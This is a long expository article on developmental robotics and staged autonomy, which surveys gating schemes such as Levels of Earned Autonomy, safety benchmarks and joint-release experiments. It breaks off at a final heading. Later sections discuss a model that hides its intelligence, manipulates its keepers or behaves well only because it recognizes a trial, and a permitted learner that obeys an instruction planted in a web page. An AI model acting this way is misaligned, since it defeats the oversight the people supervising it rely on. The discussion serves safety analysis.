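# Developmental robotics and staged autonomy: widening a robot's abilities after demonstrated safe work

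## What staged autonomy means and where the idea comes from

Staged autonomy is a way of bringing a learning robot into use, starting with a simple body and narrow permissions. People then extend its body, tools or permissions in steps, taking each step only if evidence from the previous one supports it. The idea draws on developmental robotics, which uses ideas from infant development to study robots that build up abilities through experience. It also resembles the licensing of learner drivers and trainee surgeons, who must show that they can work safely under supervision before they may work alone. Supporters therefore claim both that staging helps a robot learn and that it keeps people safe, but evidence for one claim is not necessarily evidence for the other.

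### From a camera on wheels to a kitchen knife

A household robot might begin as a wheeled base with a camera, able to look at things and drive up to them. It is slow and low to the ground, but it can still bump a shin, trip someone in the dark or roll off a stair. If it weighs 20 kilograms and moves at half a metre per second, it carries 2.5 joules of kinetic energy. Kinetic energy rises with the square of speed, so at one metre per second it would carry 10 joules. A simple speed limit therefore provides much of the protection.

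The robot then gets an arm, which extends its reach from the floor to the table top, the stove and the face of a seated person. A person bumped by the base can usually step back, but an arm can trap a hand against a counter and keep pressing. Haddadin, Albu-Schäffer and Hirzinger (2010), in *Soft-tissue injury in robotics*, noted that earlier robotics research had dealt mostly with blunt impacts of this sort, and had measured how a robot's mass and speed affect the outcome with and without the person clamped in place.

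A gripper adds a pinching force, which is usually small. The larger change is that the robot can now move other things, so the possible harm depends on whether it is holding, say, a cushion or a full kettle. Some harm can also happen after the robot has left the room, for example if it sets a plastic bowl on a hot plate.

The kitchen knife adds a few centimetres of reach and no force, but it reduces the area of contact. A push of 50 newtons, about the weight of five litres of water, produces a pressure of half a megapascal through a blunt fingertip with a contact area of one square centimetre, and 50 megapascals through a knife point of one square millimetre. Motions that were harmless at every earlier step can now cut. In *Experimental Safety Study on Soft-tissue Injury in Robotics*, Haddadin, Albu-Schäffer and colleagues (2011) therefore treated sharp tools as a separate step in robot safety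 analysis and tested them on biological tissue. According to Live Science's *Knife-Wielding Robots Could Soon Invade the Kitchen*, the group tested them on a lump of silicone, a dead pig's leg and the arm of the study leader, who had volunteered.

Later work turned such injury data into limits on motion. *On making robots understand safety* (2012) describes a supervisor program that sets safe speeds from three quantities at each point where the robot might strike someone: its velocity, its geometry and its reflected inertia, which is roughly the mass the person would feel in the collision. Adding a part to the robot changes at least one of these, which matters for any scheme that promotes a robot on its record. Ten thousand harmless contacts with an empty gripper tell us almost nothing about how badly a contact would injure someone once the gripper holds a blade, although they are reasonable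 evidence of how often the robot touches people.

### Basic terms

A degree of freedom is one independent way a body can move, such as rotating one joint. The wheeled base has two, driving and turning, and a typical arm adds six or seven. A policy is the rule, usually a trained neural network, that turns what the robot senses into what it does. In reinforcement learning, a common way to obtain a policy, the robot learns by trial and error from a signal that scores the results of its actions.

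A gate is the test and the decision that stand between one stage and the next. Before fitting the arm, the owner of the wheeled robot might require 500 hours of driving without an intervention, which is any occasion when a person has to stop, correct or take over from the robot. Somebody still has to decide whether the test result is good enough. A sensible scheme also includes demotion, which returns the robot to a narrower stage when its performance worsens or when the evidence for its safety no longer applies, for example because the family has moved house.

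Capability is what a robot can do, and permission is what it is allowed to do in a given place and task. A robot may be capable of slicing carrots but not permitted to do so while a child is in the kitchen. The crudest way to enforce permission is to build the robot without an arm, so that a software fault cannot cause a dangerous arm movement. A subtler way is to place a fixed check beneath the learned policy. *Physical AI* (Physical Intelligence Team at Shanghai AI Laboratory, 2026), a long survey of the field, describes layered controllers in which a low-level controller accepts a goal from a higher layer only if the goal lies inside a verified operating envelope. Otherwise it modifies or rejects the command and reports why.

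The distinction has become more important with robot foundation models, which are large models pretrained on broad data and adapted to control many robots or perform many tasks. An infant, or a robot that learns from scratch, gains capability slowly, and its permissions can grow at the same pace. A robot running a foundation model may be able to do many things from its first day of use. Staging its autonomy means withholding permission for things it may already be able to do, which makes the comparison with a growing child much weaker.

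### Turing's two proposals

The mathematician Alan Turing wrote about both halves of the subject, two years apart, but did not connect them. In *Intelligent Machinery*, a 1948 report for Britain's National Physical Laboratory, he considered building a thinking machine by replacing the parts of a man with machinery, such as television cameras, microphones, wheels and mechanical hands. To find things out for itself, the machine would have to roam the countryside, and Turing remarked that the danger to ordinary citizens would be serious. This was an early statement of the safety problem, but he did not propose solving it in stages. He thought the method was sure to work but too slow and impracticable, and proposed to work instead on a "brain" more or less without a body.

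In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), Turing proposed that programmers write a simple "child programme" and educate it, instead of trying to write an adult mind. He expected the first attempts to be poor, and suggested that experimenters teach one child machine, see how well it learns, alter it and try again, much as evolution does but faster. His machine would have no legs and perhaps no eyes. He left them out because he thought them inessential, not for safety, and cited Helen Keller as proof that education is possible as long as teacher and pupil can communicate with each other.

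Turing's "Computing Machinery and Intelligence" contains a fair description of reinforcement learning. The designer builds the machine so that events shortly before a punishment signal become less likely to recur, and events before a reward signal become more likely to. Turing also saw that if the teacher has no other way to communicate, the information that reaches the pupil cannot exceed the number of rewards and punishments given. He therefore wanted an additional channel for giving orders in a symbolic language.

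Turing also wrote that the teacher of a learning machine will often be "very largely ignorant" of what is going on inside it, though still able to some extent to predict its behaviour. He added that processes a machine has learnt do not give complete certainty of result. Whoever decides at a gate whether to promote a machine therefore has to judge mainly by watching what it does, and has to accept some remaining chance of error. An engineer who certifies a lift is better placed, because the engineer can inspect the mechanism.

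### The field's formation around 2000

Systematic work on robots that develop began only at the end of the 1990s. In April 2000 the US National Science Foundation and the defence research agency DARPA funded a first workshop at Michigan State University. That October, *Computational Autonomous Mental Development*, a white paper by Weng, McClelland and colleagues (2000) addressed to several American funding agencies, called for a new research initiative. The same seven authors, who included the developmental psychologist Esther Thelen and the neuroscientist Mriganka Sur, made the case in *Science* in January 2001. Their article, *Autonomous Mental Development by Robots and Animals*, proposed development as an alternative to the existing ways of making an intelligent machine. Researchers programmed the machine directly for a task, fed human-edited data to a task-specific learning program, or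 let robots evolve over generations by survival of the fittest.

The difference has a compact formal statement in Weng and Zhang, in *Developmental Robots*. In ordinary robotics a human designer *H* receives a task *T* and a description *E* of the conditions in which the robot will work, and produces a machine *A*:

*A* = *H*(*E*, *T*)

In developmental robotics the designer does not know the tasks. The newborn machine, at time zero, depends on the conditions alone:

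*A*(0) = *H*(*E*)

Everything after that comes from experience. Teachers can influence the robot only through its sensors and effectors. They can physically guide its arm, or press a "good" or "bad" button while it tries things. They typically teach one task at a time, and the robot uses earlier skills to learn later ones. For biological support, Weng and Zhang cited work in which Sur's group rerouted visual input into the auditory cortex of young animals. That tissue took on a visual representation, which suggests that the brain's learning machinery is less task-specific than many roboticists had assumed.

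The missing *T* means that the designer does not know the tasks and so cannot list their hazards in advance. Somebody has to analyze the hazards later, each time the robot takes up a new task or tool, and a gate is a natural place to do it. Weng and Zhang did not draw this conclusion, but they mentioned safety as something a humanoid needs and as one reason why programming a humanoid by hand is so hard.

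Lungarella, Metta and colleagues (2003) wrote the young field's standard survey, *Developmental robotics*. They wrote that engineers wanted more autonomous, adaptable and sociable robots, and saw infant development as a source of methods. They also described psychologists and neuroscientists who wanted to test theories of development by building them into a physical machine, where they could lesion or augment the sensors and motors without the ethical problems of doing so to a child. The survey included only studies that used a real robot and addressed a hypothesis from developmental science, about thirty in all. The robots learned to reach, to follow a person's gaze, to imitate, to swing and to babble.

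The long-term aim was open-ended, cumulative learning, in which a robot keeps learning skills that nobody specified, each building on the last. Progress has been patchy. More than twenty years after the survey, *Physical AI* reports that researchers have typically demonstrated the field's mechanisms separately and over short periods.

### The learning claim and the safety claim

According to the learning claim, a robot learns more easily if it starts with limited abilities, mainly because it has fewer possibilities to search. If each degree of freedom has just ten settings, a body with two degrees of freedom has 100 postures, an arm with seven has ten million, and Dav, a humanoid with 43 that Weng and Zhang describe, has 10 to the power of 43. A robot that explores so many postures at random will try almost none of them. Holding most joints still at first makes the search manageable, and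 what the robot learns can guide it when the other joints are freed. Lungarella and colleagues collected similar arguments about infants. On one influential hypothesis, a newborn's apparent defects, such as blurred vision and weak muscles, protect it from more information than it could use.

The safety claim is that staging limits the harm a robot can do while it is still making beginner's mistakes, and that its record at each stage gives people grounds for trusting it with the next. Making learning easier doesn't guarantee either benefit. A robot might master reaching twice as fast because it started with a locked wrist, but still be just as likely to hit someone once the wrist is free. Staging can also protect people while limiting what the robot learns, since a robot barred from the stove gets no experience with heat.

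Developmental robotics rests on the learning claim. The survey by Lungarella and colleagues lists ten facets of development that robot designers can draw on, including constraints, self-exploration and social interaction, but not the protection of bystanders. Infant development doesn't supply a model for a gate either. The survey describes it as decentralized, with no executive in charge, and messy enough to include regressions. A baby doesn't have to pass a test before its muscles strengthen. The closest equivalent to a gate is scaffolding, the help that adults give a child and gradually withdraw as the child's confidence grows.

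In *Bringing up robot*, Blank, Kumar and colleagues (2005) proposed an early design for a staged robot mind, built as a stack of control levels. The lowest level consists of built-in reflexes that let the robot wander and avoid obstacles. Each level above learns to recognize patterns and predict what comes next. When it can accurately predict the behaviour of the level below, it takes over control, and exploration starts one level higher. This condition is measurable, but it tests prediction rather than safety. A level could pass while correctly predicting that the robot is about to hit a table leg. Each newly promoted level also takes priority over those below it, including the obstacle-avoiding reflexes. A designer concerned with safety would reverse that order and let the fixed reflexes override the learned behaviour.

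Blank and colleagues wanted their robot to leave situations that it predicts too easily and seek out ones that are neither trivial nor chaotic, because they suspected that it would learn best there. Near people, accidents are more likely in situations that a robot can only partly predict. Their published experiments used a simulated robot, so this danger did not arise. Researchers have since begun to treat safety as something to measure. *Physical AI* includes "safety cost" among the things that evaluations of developmental robots should measure, along with skill retention and the effort required of human tutors. Current schemes for giving robots more autonomy make safety a condition for promotion, while most experiments with infant-like constraints still measure learning.

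The available kinds of evidence differ in how well they test the two claims. A design argument can show that a scheme is coherent and which accidents it should prevent, but it gives no accident rate. Laboratory experiments that compare a robot starting with few joints against one starting with all of them test the learning claim directly, but they test the safety claim only if the experimenters also counted collisions or excessive forces. Probability theory can be used to calculate how many safe completions would support a given accident rate, but only if the next stage resembles the last, which the knife example shows is a big assumption. Learning theory offers proofs about safe exploration, which means trying new actions while keeping the chance of harm within a stated limit. These proofs depend on their assumptions, and *Physical AI* warns that in control theory generally, a proof written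 for continuous time may not hold under slow sampling, communication delay or a wrong estimate of the robot's own state. Trial-and-error studies on physical machines show how many hours, breakages and interventions learning takes. Simulator results can hide these because of the simulation-to-reality gap, the difference between a policy's performance in a simulator and on a physical robot. Records of deployed machines come closest to counting injuries to the public, but operators choose where their machines work and when to expand, so a good record may partly reflect easy conditions.

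## Proposals for robots that earn wider permissions

### The argument from a weak start

In the short paper *Safe Baby AGI* (2015), Bieger, Thórisson and Wang argued for letting a machine with artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning one able to handle environments that its designers did not foresee, grow up under observation. They were replying to writers who wanted to slow or stop AGI research until theorists could guarantee its safety. The three researchers thought no such guarantee was possible, because a learning machine's long-term behaviour depends on its experience as well as its design. People therefore have to learn about that behaviour by watching the machine, since they cannot work it out from the source code.

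Bieger and colleagues argued that people can safely let a machine develop because it starts out ignorant and weak, with no experience and only the hardware and knowledge its makers gave it. To become dangerous, it would have to acquire much more, and its keepers could notice. For example, a machine might learn to read and gain internet access. Whichever came second would open up a vast store of knowledge, so its keepers should be especially careful at that point. Bieger and colleagues added that even the most dramatic forecasts do not have a machine going from harmless to a threat to humanity in a single step, which leaves people a chance to intervene. They recommended letting the machine develop only as far as its keepers are comfortable with.

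One objection is that a clever machine might manipulate its keepers or hide its intelligence. Bieger and colleagues replied that a machine at the level of a baby could do neither, and that its keepers should easily detect early signs of trouble, such as rapid self-improvement or learning about warfare. They also thought a machine was unlikely to consider using skills it lacked and had never been taught.

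The paper contains no experiments, and it states that any proposal about the safety of AGI is weak conjecture until such machines exist. It also gives no test for when to widen a robot's abilities, since "comfortable" is not a specific criterion. But the argument is easier to accept for a robot's body than for its mind, because a machine may learn a skill without anyone noticing, while a new arm has to be ordered and attached by a person.

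Robots built with the methods of developmental robotics start with weak abilities and have so far remained weak. In *Bootstrapping Developmental AIs*, Stefik and Price (2024) proposed that a machine begin with innate competences, add others by exploring, and later learn from people through communication and reading. They criticized mainstream developers for aiming straight for adult abilities and then testing the result, patching each failure without knowing where the next will appear. They also acknowledged that developmental AIs have not surpassed pre-toddler children. In one of their examples, a toddler sees his father struggling with an armful of presents and opens the closet door for him. To do the same, a robot would have to work out the father's goal, see that his hands are full and predict that he will drop something. A robot that can't do this may be easy to supervise, but few households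 would find it very useful.

### Raising models

The comparison with childhood has recently returned in work on large language models, the text-predicting systems behind chatbots. Developers normally pretrain such a model on a huge amount of text and train it to behave well afterwards. In *From Model Training to Model Raising*, Aydin, Cyron and colleagues (2025) proposed building in values from the start by rewriting the training text as the first-person experiences of a single narrator and ordering it from simple to complex. Early text might define honesty, and later text might describe ethical dilemmas in medicine. They expected that a model raised this way would be less able to use its skills against its values, but they presented this as an idea to consider and trained no model. Unlike staged autonomy, model raising orders what a machine learns without restricting what it may do, so someone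 would still have to test a robot raised this way before letting it use dangerous tools such as knives.

Drechsler and Plump (2026), in *Formal Raising*, added rules that a program can check. Each rule has a priority, and some rules are strict. The program lists which rules each possible action would break, then compares the actions from the highest priority downwards until it finds a difference, which decides between them. In their example ranking, protection of life has priority 100 and keeping commitments has priority 30. A robot that had promised dinner at seven would therefore serve it late if carving the meat on time endangered a child at the counter, and nobody would have to write a special exception for that case. The program must still be told that the child is in danger, and Drechsler and Plump point out that a formally correct decision can still be wrong if the description of the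 situation is wrong. A robot gets that description from cameras and a learned model.

Their second paper, *Secure Formal Raising* (Drechsler and Plump, 2026), comes closer to staged permission. In it, a teacher gives one learner a permit for one kind of operation. The permit has a deadline, covers a single use and lapses whenever a teacher changes the learner's rules. The program refuses any action if the required evidence is unknown or contradictory. An exhaustive check of a small version covered 6,262 states and more than 72 million transitions, and found no breach of the six security rules. However, it found 21,708 permitted operations whose instructions came from an unconfirmed source. A learner with a valid permit could carry out an order that an outsider had planted in a web page, much as a robot allowed to open the front door might obey a note from a stranger. Drechsler and Plump fixed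 this by also requiring confirmation of the source. They have not tried the permits, which cover software calls and data exports, on a robot.

### Levels of Earned Autonomy

Wybe Labs, a company with offices in Norway and the United States, has drafted a much more detailed scheme for robots called Levels of Earned Autonomy (LEA). Eide and Holt (2026), in *ARC*, present it as the last of three checks. The first tests the robot's AI model. In the second, an independent body assesses the complete robot on eight abilities, including planning and recognizing the limits of its authority. The third, LEA, determines what the robot may do in a particular place. The paper is a company preprint that has not been peer reviewed, and LEA has no legal standing.

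LEA issues grants, each covering one identified robot, one class of task and one site. The same machine can therefore work with little supervision in a warehouse and under constant supervision in a care home. Every grant has a status and four ratings:

| Rating | Levels | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | A0 teleoperated; A1 assisted execution; A2 supervised task autonomy; A3 conditional autonomy; A4 limited high autonomy; A5 open autonomy | A robot cannot currently qualify for A5 |
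| Human contact | C0 none; C1 proximity and interaction; C2 physical assistance; C3 clinical and bodily actions | C2 allows at most A2, with live supervision; C3 allows at most A1 |
| Environment | E0 controlled industrial; E1 certified institution; E2 private household | Evidence from a lower class does not count in a higher one |
| Learning mode | LM0 frozen; LM1 gated updates; LM2 learning on site; LM3 learning across a fleet | LM0 and LM1 allow at most A4; LM2 at most A3; LM3 at most A2 unless each site gates the updates |

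The limits combine, so a robot that learns on site could reach A3 for carrying trays but only A2 for helping people out of chairs. Eide and Holt restrict learning robots because they adapt on site and may behave differently after a month than they did when assessed.

A grant starts as provisional and becomes earned when the robot passes a gate. For conditional autonomy near people in an institution (A3, C1, E1), the illustrative gate has four conditions:

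- at least 400 supervised hours of that task at that site
- at most 0.25 interventions per 100 hours, counting those attributable to the robot's behaviour
- at least 98% correct use of the fallback procedure
- no unresolved incident involving a minor injury, a near miss or anything worse

The second condition allows exactly one intervention in 400 hours. When something goes wrong, the robot has to follow the fallback procedure: secure whatever it is holding, announce its status, withdraw to a safe position, notify the responsible person and wait. If it meets 50 such problems, it is allowed to mishandle one. Escaping a problem by luck, without following the procedure, counts against it.

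Demotion is automatic. When a grant stops meeting its conditions, it is suspended and the robot drops one autonomy level. A minor injury or near miss triggers suspension. An injury that needs treatment, or any harm to a vulnerable person, triggers revocation and a mandatory report. This takes the decision away from managers who might prefer to keep a useful machine running, although they could still influence how people record an incident.

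Eide and Holt use the example of a wheeled robot that delivers meals in a care home. They give it invented scores on the eight abilities, with a weighted average of 857. It scores only 720 for generalization, or performance outside the conditions it trained in, which is below an illustrative minimum of 750. The average alone would have hidden this weakness, the one most relevant to giving a robot new work. Because of the low score, the robot starts with a provisional grant at A2 and works towards A3.

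The scheme's numbers are not based on experiments. Eide and Holt call them "informed governance proposals" and "not empirically validated optima", and hope that a Nordic research programme on care robots, running until 2029, will provide data for adjusting them. They don't show how they arrived at the figure of 400 hours. It is a separate question of probability how much one can infer about rare accidents from such a record.

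### Grading the evidence

*Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey by researchers at the company Xspark AI and several Chinese universities, proposes six levels that grade how strong the case is for trusting a particular robot with a particular task under stated conditions.

At T0, nobody has substantiated any claim about the robot, however impressive its demonstrations. T1 covers narrow, mostly predefined behaviour under constant supervision, with independent limits on speed, force and workspace. T2 covers selected skills, with monitoring and a person ready to take over. At T3, the robot handles a complete task within validated conditions and must detect that it is leaving them early enough to ask for help. At T4, it handles several tasks and deals with foreseeable failures without waiting for a person. At T5, the case for trusting the robot stays sound as its software,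 tasks and surroundings change, because a controlled process keeps checking whether the evidence still applies. T5 does not grant open-ended freedom, as LEA's A5 does.

To decide whether a robot can move up a level, assessors look at its capability, its remaining risk, its hardware and control safeguards, the supporting evidence, and the arrangements for supervising it and managing changes. The weakest safety-critical item caps the level. A robot with a very general model may stay at T1 because its monitoring is poor, and a narrow industrial machine may reach T4. The largest change in responsibility comes between T3 and T4, because people may not be able to rescue a T4 robot in time. A robot moves down if its evidence expires, its monitoring fails, an incident stays unresolved or its configuration changes.

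The survey leaves all numerical thresholds to specialists in each field, so it is not enough on its own to decide when a robot should gain wider permissions. It also identifies a weakness in schemes that promote robots for a clean record. A robot may have no recorded harm because of light use, cautious operators, incomplete reporting or chance, and any of these could help it meet LEA's condition on incidents.

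Zhu and Cai (2026) reviewed AI agents in software, robotics and laboratories in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*. They propose "justified delegation", in which people widen a system's scope of action only where evidence supports its provenance, the bounds on its authority, failure detection, safe recovery and human control. These could serve as the headings of a staged assurance case, a structured argument linking a safety claim to its evidence, which engineers extend before they widen the robot's permissions. Zhu and Cai also insist that a test result applies only to the tested combination of model, surrounding software, environment and the person or institution delegating the work. If any of these changes, the result needs to be reviewed. They found stronger evidence for agents' ability to operate more kinds of equipment than for their ability to complete work reliably or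 recover from errors. They present justified delegation as a rule of thumb, with no score or threshold.

### Promotion one skill at a time

For a promotion rule written out as a formula, the best source concerns office software. Weber and Taneja (2026), in *The Digital Apprentice*, a preprint from the company Pheo, describe an AI assistant that holds a separate tier for each skill. It begins by observing and then produces drafts in isolation. Next it produces work that a person must approve before it takes effect, and finally it works independently under monitoring. From the isolated drafts onwards, promotion depends on the correction rate ρ, the share of outputs in a batch that a person had to correct:

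- ρ is lower than it was three batches earlier
- ρ is at or below a fixed threshold
- enough outputs pass an automatic quality score, if a validated one exists
- a person authorizes the promotion

The robot automatically loses its tier if ρ rises too far or if the program's uncertainty about unfamiliar inputs gets too high. It must pass the whole test again to regain the tier.

If the first condition is read literally, an assistant that made no errors three batches ago could never be promoted, because it cannot improve on zero errors. Weber and Taneja had in mind an apprentice who gets better with practice, which does not describe a robot that is already competent when it arrives.

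The preprint acknowledges that a low correction rate may mean either that the assistant is good or that the reviewer has stopped paying attention. It recommends monitoring reviewers and periodically planting test items to see whether they catch them. Reviewing a robot's work is harder still, because a manager can read a draft letter before it goes out, but someone who approves a planned grasp cannot see in advance that the cup will slip. The preprint's pilot scored text from 40 to 60 prompts per condition and did not test the promotion rule.

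*Stop Simulating, Start Experiencing*, an informal proposal by the blogger paoloai, has a household robot practise in a furnished test house under tight limits on force and speed, which relax as it meets successive targets. The robot graduates when it has fewer than 0.1 falls per hour, more than 92% successful grasps, more than 95% successful navigation and 48 hours of continuous operation without operator intervention. The gradual limits are sensible because they keep early mistakes mild. The scheme's safety also depends heavily on the graduation figures, which are illustrative and rather lenient. A robot could fall four times in its last 48 hours and still qualify for a family home, provided nobody had to step in.

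### Fitting the arm

Suppose the wheeled household robot has earned an LEA grant at A3 for driving around one home and finding lost objects. Its owner now fits an arm and wants it to clear cups from the table. This is a new class of task, so the robot needs a new grant, which starts as provisional, perhaps at A2, with somebody supervising. The driving record stays with the driving grant and doesn't count towards the new one.

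Adding an arm to a robot also means reviewing its existing permission to drive unsupervised, because an extended arm raises the robot's centre of gravity and widens the space it sweeps when it turns. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* lists mechanical changes among those that should trigger an impact analysis, and says that a changed body may require a new evaluation of the whole system. A careful owner would return the robot to supervised driving until someone had checked it with the arm attached.

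Clearing a table near seated people is rated C1. If the owner later wants the robot to steady a grandparent who is getting up, that is C2, and the robot is limited to A2 with live supervision no matter how long it has spent clearing tables. The home is E2, so hours that the same model of robot has worked in care homes don't count either. Eide and Holt give thresholds only for an institution, but if the owner borrowed them, the robot would need 400 supervised hours of clearing tables. At half an hour a day, that would take 800 days, or more than two years. A family would have to do all the supervision themselves, while a care home can share it among staff who are already present.

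As Eide and Holt describe LEA, none of its ratings covers the danger of the tool in the robot's gripper, such as a kitchen knife. The contact rating describes only the closest human contact that a task requires. Slicing carrots requires none, so it could count as C0, a lower rating than handing someone a cushion. Any protection would have to come from how the classes of task are defined. If carrying cups and slicing vegetables both count as "kitchen help", a robot that had spent 400 hours carrying cups would be allowed to use the knife. Giving each tool its own class would make the scheme much safer, but every new tool would require another 400 hours.

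### Robots that do not start as infants

*Safe Baby AGI* assumes that the machine starts without experience, but a robot running a foundation model does not. Bieger and colleagues wanted to guard the combination of reading and the contents of the internet, and such a model has largely acquired both before the robot first moves. Adding a gripper can then give the robot many abilities at once, so designers can no longer rely much on the assumption that the machine will not think of using skills it lacks.

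A knowledgeable robot might at least know what is dangerous. Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?*, tested this with ASIMOV-2.0, a benchmark that they built at Google DeepMind. They started from American hospital records of injuries and from industrial safety rules, used AI models to turn these into test items, and had people label the correct answers. The benchmark has three parts:

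- In 319 written scenarios, the model judges the likely injury, its severity and the effect of a proposed action. In one, a three-year-old has a pill from his grandmother's pill case in his mouth.
- In 287 generated videos of five to ten seconds, the model judges the risk and, where an injury occurs, picks the last moment at which a robot could have prevented it.
- In 164 pairs of an image and a rule, such as "I cannot lift objects over 20kg", the model points to the objects it may handle. A single point on a forbidden object counts as a violation.

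On the written scenarios, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1 identified the likely injury with an average accuracy of 92.3%. The best models were 74% accurate at judging how an action would change the risk, and 66% accurate at judging how severe an injury could be afterwards. Accuracy was lower on the videos than on text, by 27% for Claude Opus 4.1 and 40% for GPT-5. Gemini 2.5 Pro placed the last chance to intervene within half a second of the human answer in 56% of the videos. The models did worst on the rules about a robot's own body, which they broke in 38.6% to 75% of cases. Limits on the shape and type of the gripper caused some of the most frequent errors. Smaller models, which are fast enough to run on a robot, generally scored lower than large ones.

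The results on rules matter most for staged autonomy, because a permission written into a model's instructions is such a rule. Telling a robot not to touch hot pans is a poor substitute for a mechanism that stops it. A fixed check beneath the model can enforce limits on speed, force and reach, but it cannot distinguish a hot pan from a cold one without the same sort of perception the model uses.

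The violation rates do not predict accident rates, because no robot moved in these tests, the image prompts were designed to stress the models, and the models date from 2025. Training can also reduce violations. Jindal and colleagues trained a Gemini robotics model on 200 further examples, teaching it to list every object and check each against the rule before answering. It then had the lowest violation rate of all the models they compared, with no significant loss of pointing accuracy. But the training examples were produced in the same way as the test, so the improvement may be smaller on different kinds of rules and scenes. Eide and Holt also read too much into the benchmark when they use it as evidence that models cannot properly refuse a care-home resident who asks for insulin, since pointing at objects in a picture doesn't test that ability.

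Google has since moved on to tests of behaviour over several steps. In July 2026 Google DeepMind (2026) introduced ASIMOV-Agentic together with its Gemini Robotics 2 models, to measure how an AI agent manages safety and resolves uncertainty while it works. In the model card for its reasoning model, Gemini Robotics ER 2, Google DeepMind (2026) claims significant gains in following safety instructions and monitoring human safety. These are the developer's own assessments. The company is more cautious about a safety function that would matter in a household. Its robotics models are designed to stop when a person enters their working area, but Google DeepMind's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* says this is "not a guaranteed safety-rated system".

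### Behaviour before and after promotion

Supporters of staged permission have a good answer to the objection about pretrained models. A grant under LEA requires only that people can enforce its limits, not that the robot is ignorant. Eide and Holt argue that more capable robots need such controls more, since they can do more harm without them. Staged autonomy therefore still makes sense for pretrained robots, but without the infant argument's reassurance that the machine cannot yet do anything terrible.

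Proposals to widen a robot's permissions after safe work rely heavily on the trial period. A supervised trial shows how the robot behaves while somebody is watching and ready to step in. The supervisor may prevent accidents that would have revealed a problem, and residents may take more care around a robot on probation. Aydin and colleagues consider current language models safe enough to teach other models in a shielded setting, because they think the trouble comes mostly from malicious users elsewhere. Similarly, a robot could behave perfectly for 400 hours among care-home staff and still do something foolish when a teenager tries to trick it.

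A capable model might also behave well because it has recognized the test. Bieger and colleagues answered this worry by saying that a baby AI could not deceive its keepers, but that answer does not apply to a model trained on an enormous amount of human writing. The later schemes rely on outside measurements instead of the machine's own reports. This helps against false reports, but much less against a machine that behaves differently during the trial.

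The best reply to the general worry about trials is that under LEA the robot first does the new task under supervision, at the same site and among the same people, before it is allowed to do it with less help. Promotion mainly changes the level of supervision, so the trial is far more informative than a laboratory test would be. Monitoring continues afterwards, and automatic demotion can reverse a mistaken promotion.

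Demotion helps more with some kinds of error than others. If a robot starts to drop cups, its record worsens within days and it loses the permission after breaking a few of them. But revocation comes too late to prevent the injury if the robot's first serious error is to stab someone. Protection against that first error has to come from limits on force, speed, reach and tools that stay in place however good the robot's record is.

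## Laboratory robots whose movements are released in stages

Several laboratories have limited how their robots could move and removed the limits as the robots learned, mainly to make learning easier. The robots had complete bodies from the start, unlike robots that gain new parts, but software held some joints still or switched off a sense such as touch. The results suggest that removing limits in the order that best helps a robot learn can leave people poorly protected.

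### Bernstein's problem

A person can keep a fingertip on the nose while raising and lowering the elbow, because many combinations of joint angles put the finger in the same position. A beginner has no obvious way of choosing among them. The Soviet physiologist Nikolai Bernstein made this problem of coordination famous. In his account, which appeared in English in 1967, a learner first freezes the joints furthest from the trunk, then gradually frees them, and finally exploits the dynamics of the body and its surroundings.

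Infants also gain control of their movements in stages as they learn to reach. Law, Shaw and colleagues (2014), in *A psychology based approach for longitudinal development in cognitive robotics*, collected findings from infant studies to guide the development of their robot. At about three months, infants lock the elbow and move the trunk to bring the hand closer to or further from an object. They learn to control the shoulder before the elbow and hand, and the eyes and head before the arms.

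Freezing joints makes it easier to tell which movement caused which effect. If only the shoulder turns and the hand moves left, the shoulder must have moved it, whereas a learner that turns five joints together needs many more trials to separate their effects. It also makes sense to start with the shoulder, because it can bring the hand roughly to the right place before the learner uses the wrist. On a 60-centimetre arm, turning the shoulder by ten degrees moves the hand about 10 centimetres, while turning the wrist by the same angle moves the fingertips less than 3.

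This order can appear without anyone imposing it. *Proximodistal Exploration in Motor Learning as an Emergent Property of Optimization* (2017) describes simulated arms that learned to reach while the program adapted its exploration. The joints froze and freed from the shoulder outwards without a set schedule. The experimenters also compared arms of different builds, from human-like to quite unnatural, to see how structure affected the pattern.

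For safety, the shoulder is probably the worst joint to free first, because it sweeps the hand through the largest space, with the weight of the whole arm behind it, at the stage when the robot has the least control. An order of joint use that emerges spontaneously gives even less protection than an imposed one, because nothing prevents an unpractised joint from moving.

### Lift-Constraint, Act, Saturate

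Researchers at Aberystwyth University in Wales turned staged release into a general procedure. *Staged Competence Learning in Developmental Robotics* (2007) calls it Lift-Constraint, Act, Saturate (LCAS). The designer first lists the constraints, such as a locked joint or a disabled sensor, and chooses an order for lifting them. The program lifts one constraint, waits while the robot acts until it finds little new, and lifts the next.

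Lee, Meng and Chao (2007), in *Developmental Learning for Autonomous Robots*, described an experiment with a two-jointed industrial arm that moved slowly, a few centimetres above a table. Its finger was a rod ten millimetres across, with a sensor at the tip that could detect objects underneath. The researchers left this sensor off at first, so the robot could sense only the position of its own arm.

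The program kept two flat maps, one of sensed arm positions and one of motor settings, each made up of small overlapping circles called fields. When a motor setting brought the arm to a new position, the program linked the two matching fields and could later use the link to return there.

Each field also had an excitation value, which was high when a sensation was new and fell with time and repetition. The program attended to the field with the highest value and repeated the action that had accompanied it. At the start there was no action to repeat, so a built-in reflex drove both motors at full strength and swept the hand from its resting place to the middle of the robot's body. When total excitation fell, the program generated spontaneous movements instead.

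The arm swept back and forth between its resting place and the body, then began to find the edges of its reach. By trial 100 it had recorded 54 fields along this boundary, about 85% of those possible. Once the number of new fields levelled off, the touch sensor was switched on. The arm then began to stop when it met an object and to touch the same object repeatedly. Later it moved from one object to the next in a rough cycle.

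Lee and colleagues staged the precision of the map in the same way. Large fields filled up quickly but treated neighbouring positions as identical, so the program began with a coarse map and switched to finer ones at trials 34 and 68. The arm learned all this within a few hundred trials. Lee and colleagues reported that neural-network models of similar skills typically needed about 20,000 iterations, but they did not train one on the same arm.

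The group's camera learned to centre a target by the same method. An early attempt took 15 movements, a later one took six, and eventually a single movement was enough. When the maps for the arm and the camera were nearly complete, the researchers let the two systems work together. The program learned which arm positions matched which directions of gaze, so that the arm could reach for something the camera had found, or the camera could turn to something the arm had touched.

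The robot began using touch late in this sequence, and until then its arm passed over small objects and pushed taller ones aside. The delay was reasonable for learning, since a touch is little help in locating an object until the robot knows where its own hand is. But a safety engineer would want the touch sensor on from the first movement, so that the arm could stop when it hit something.

### A formula for saturation

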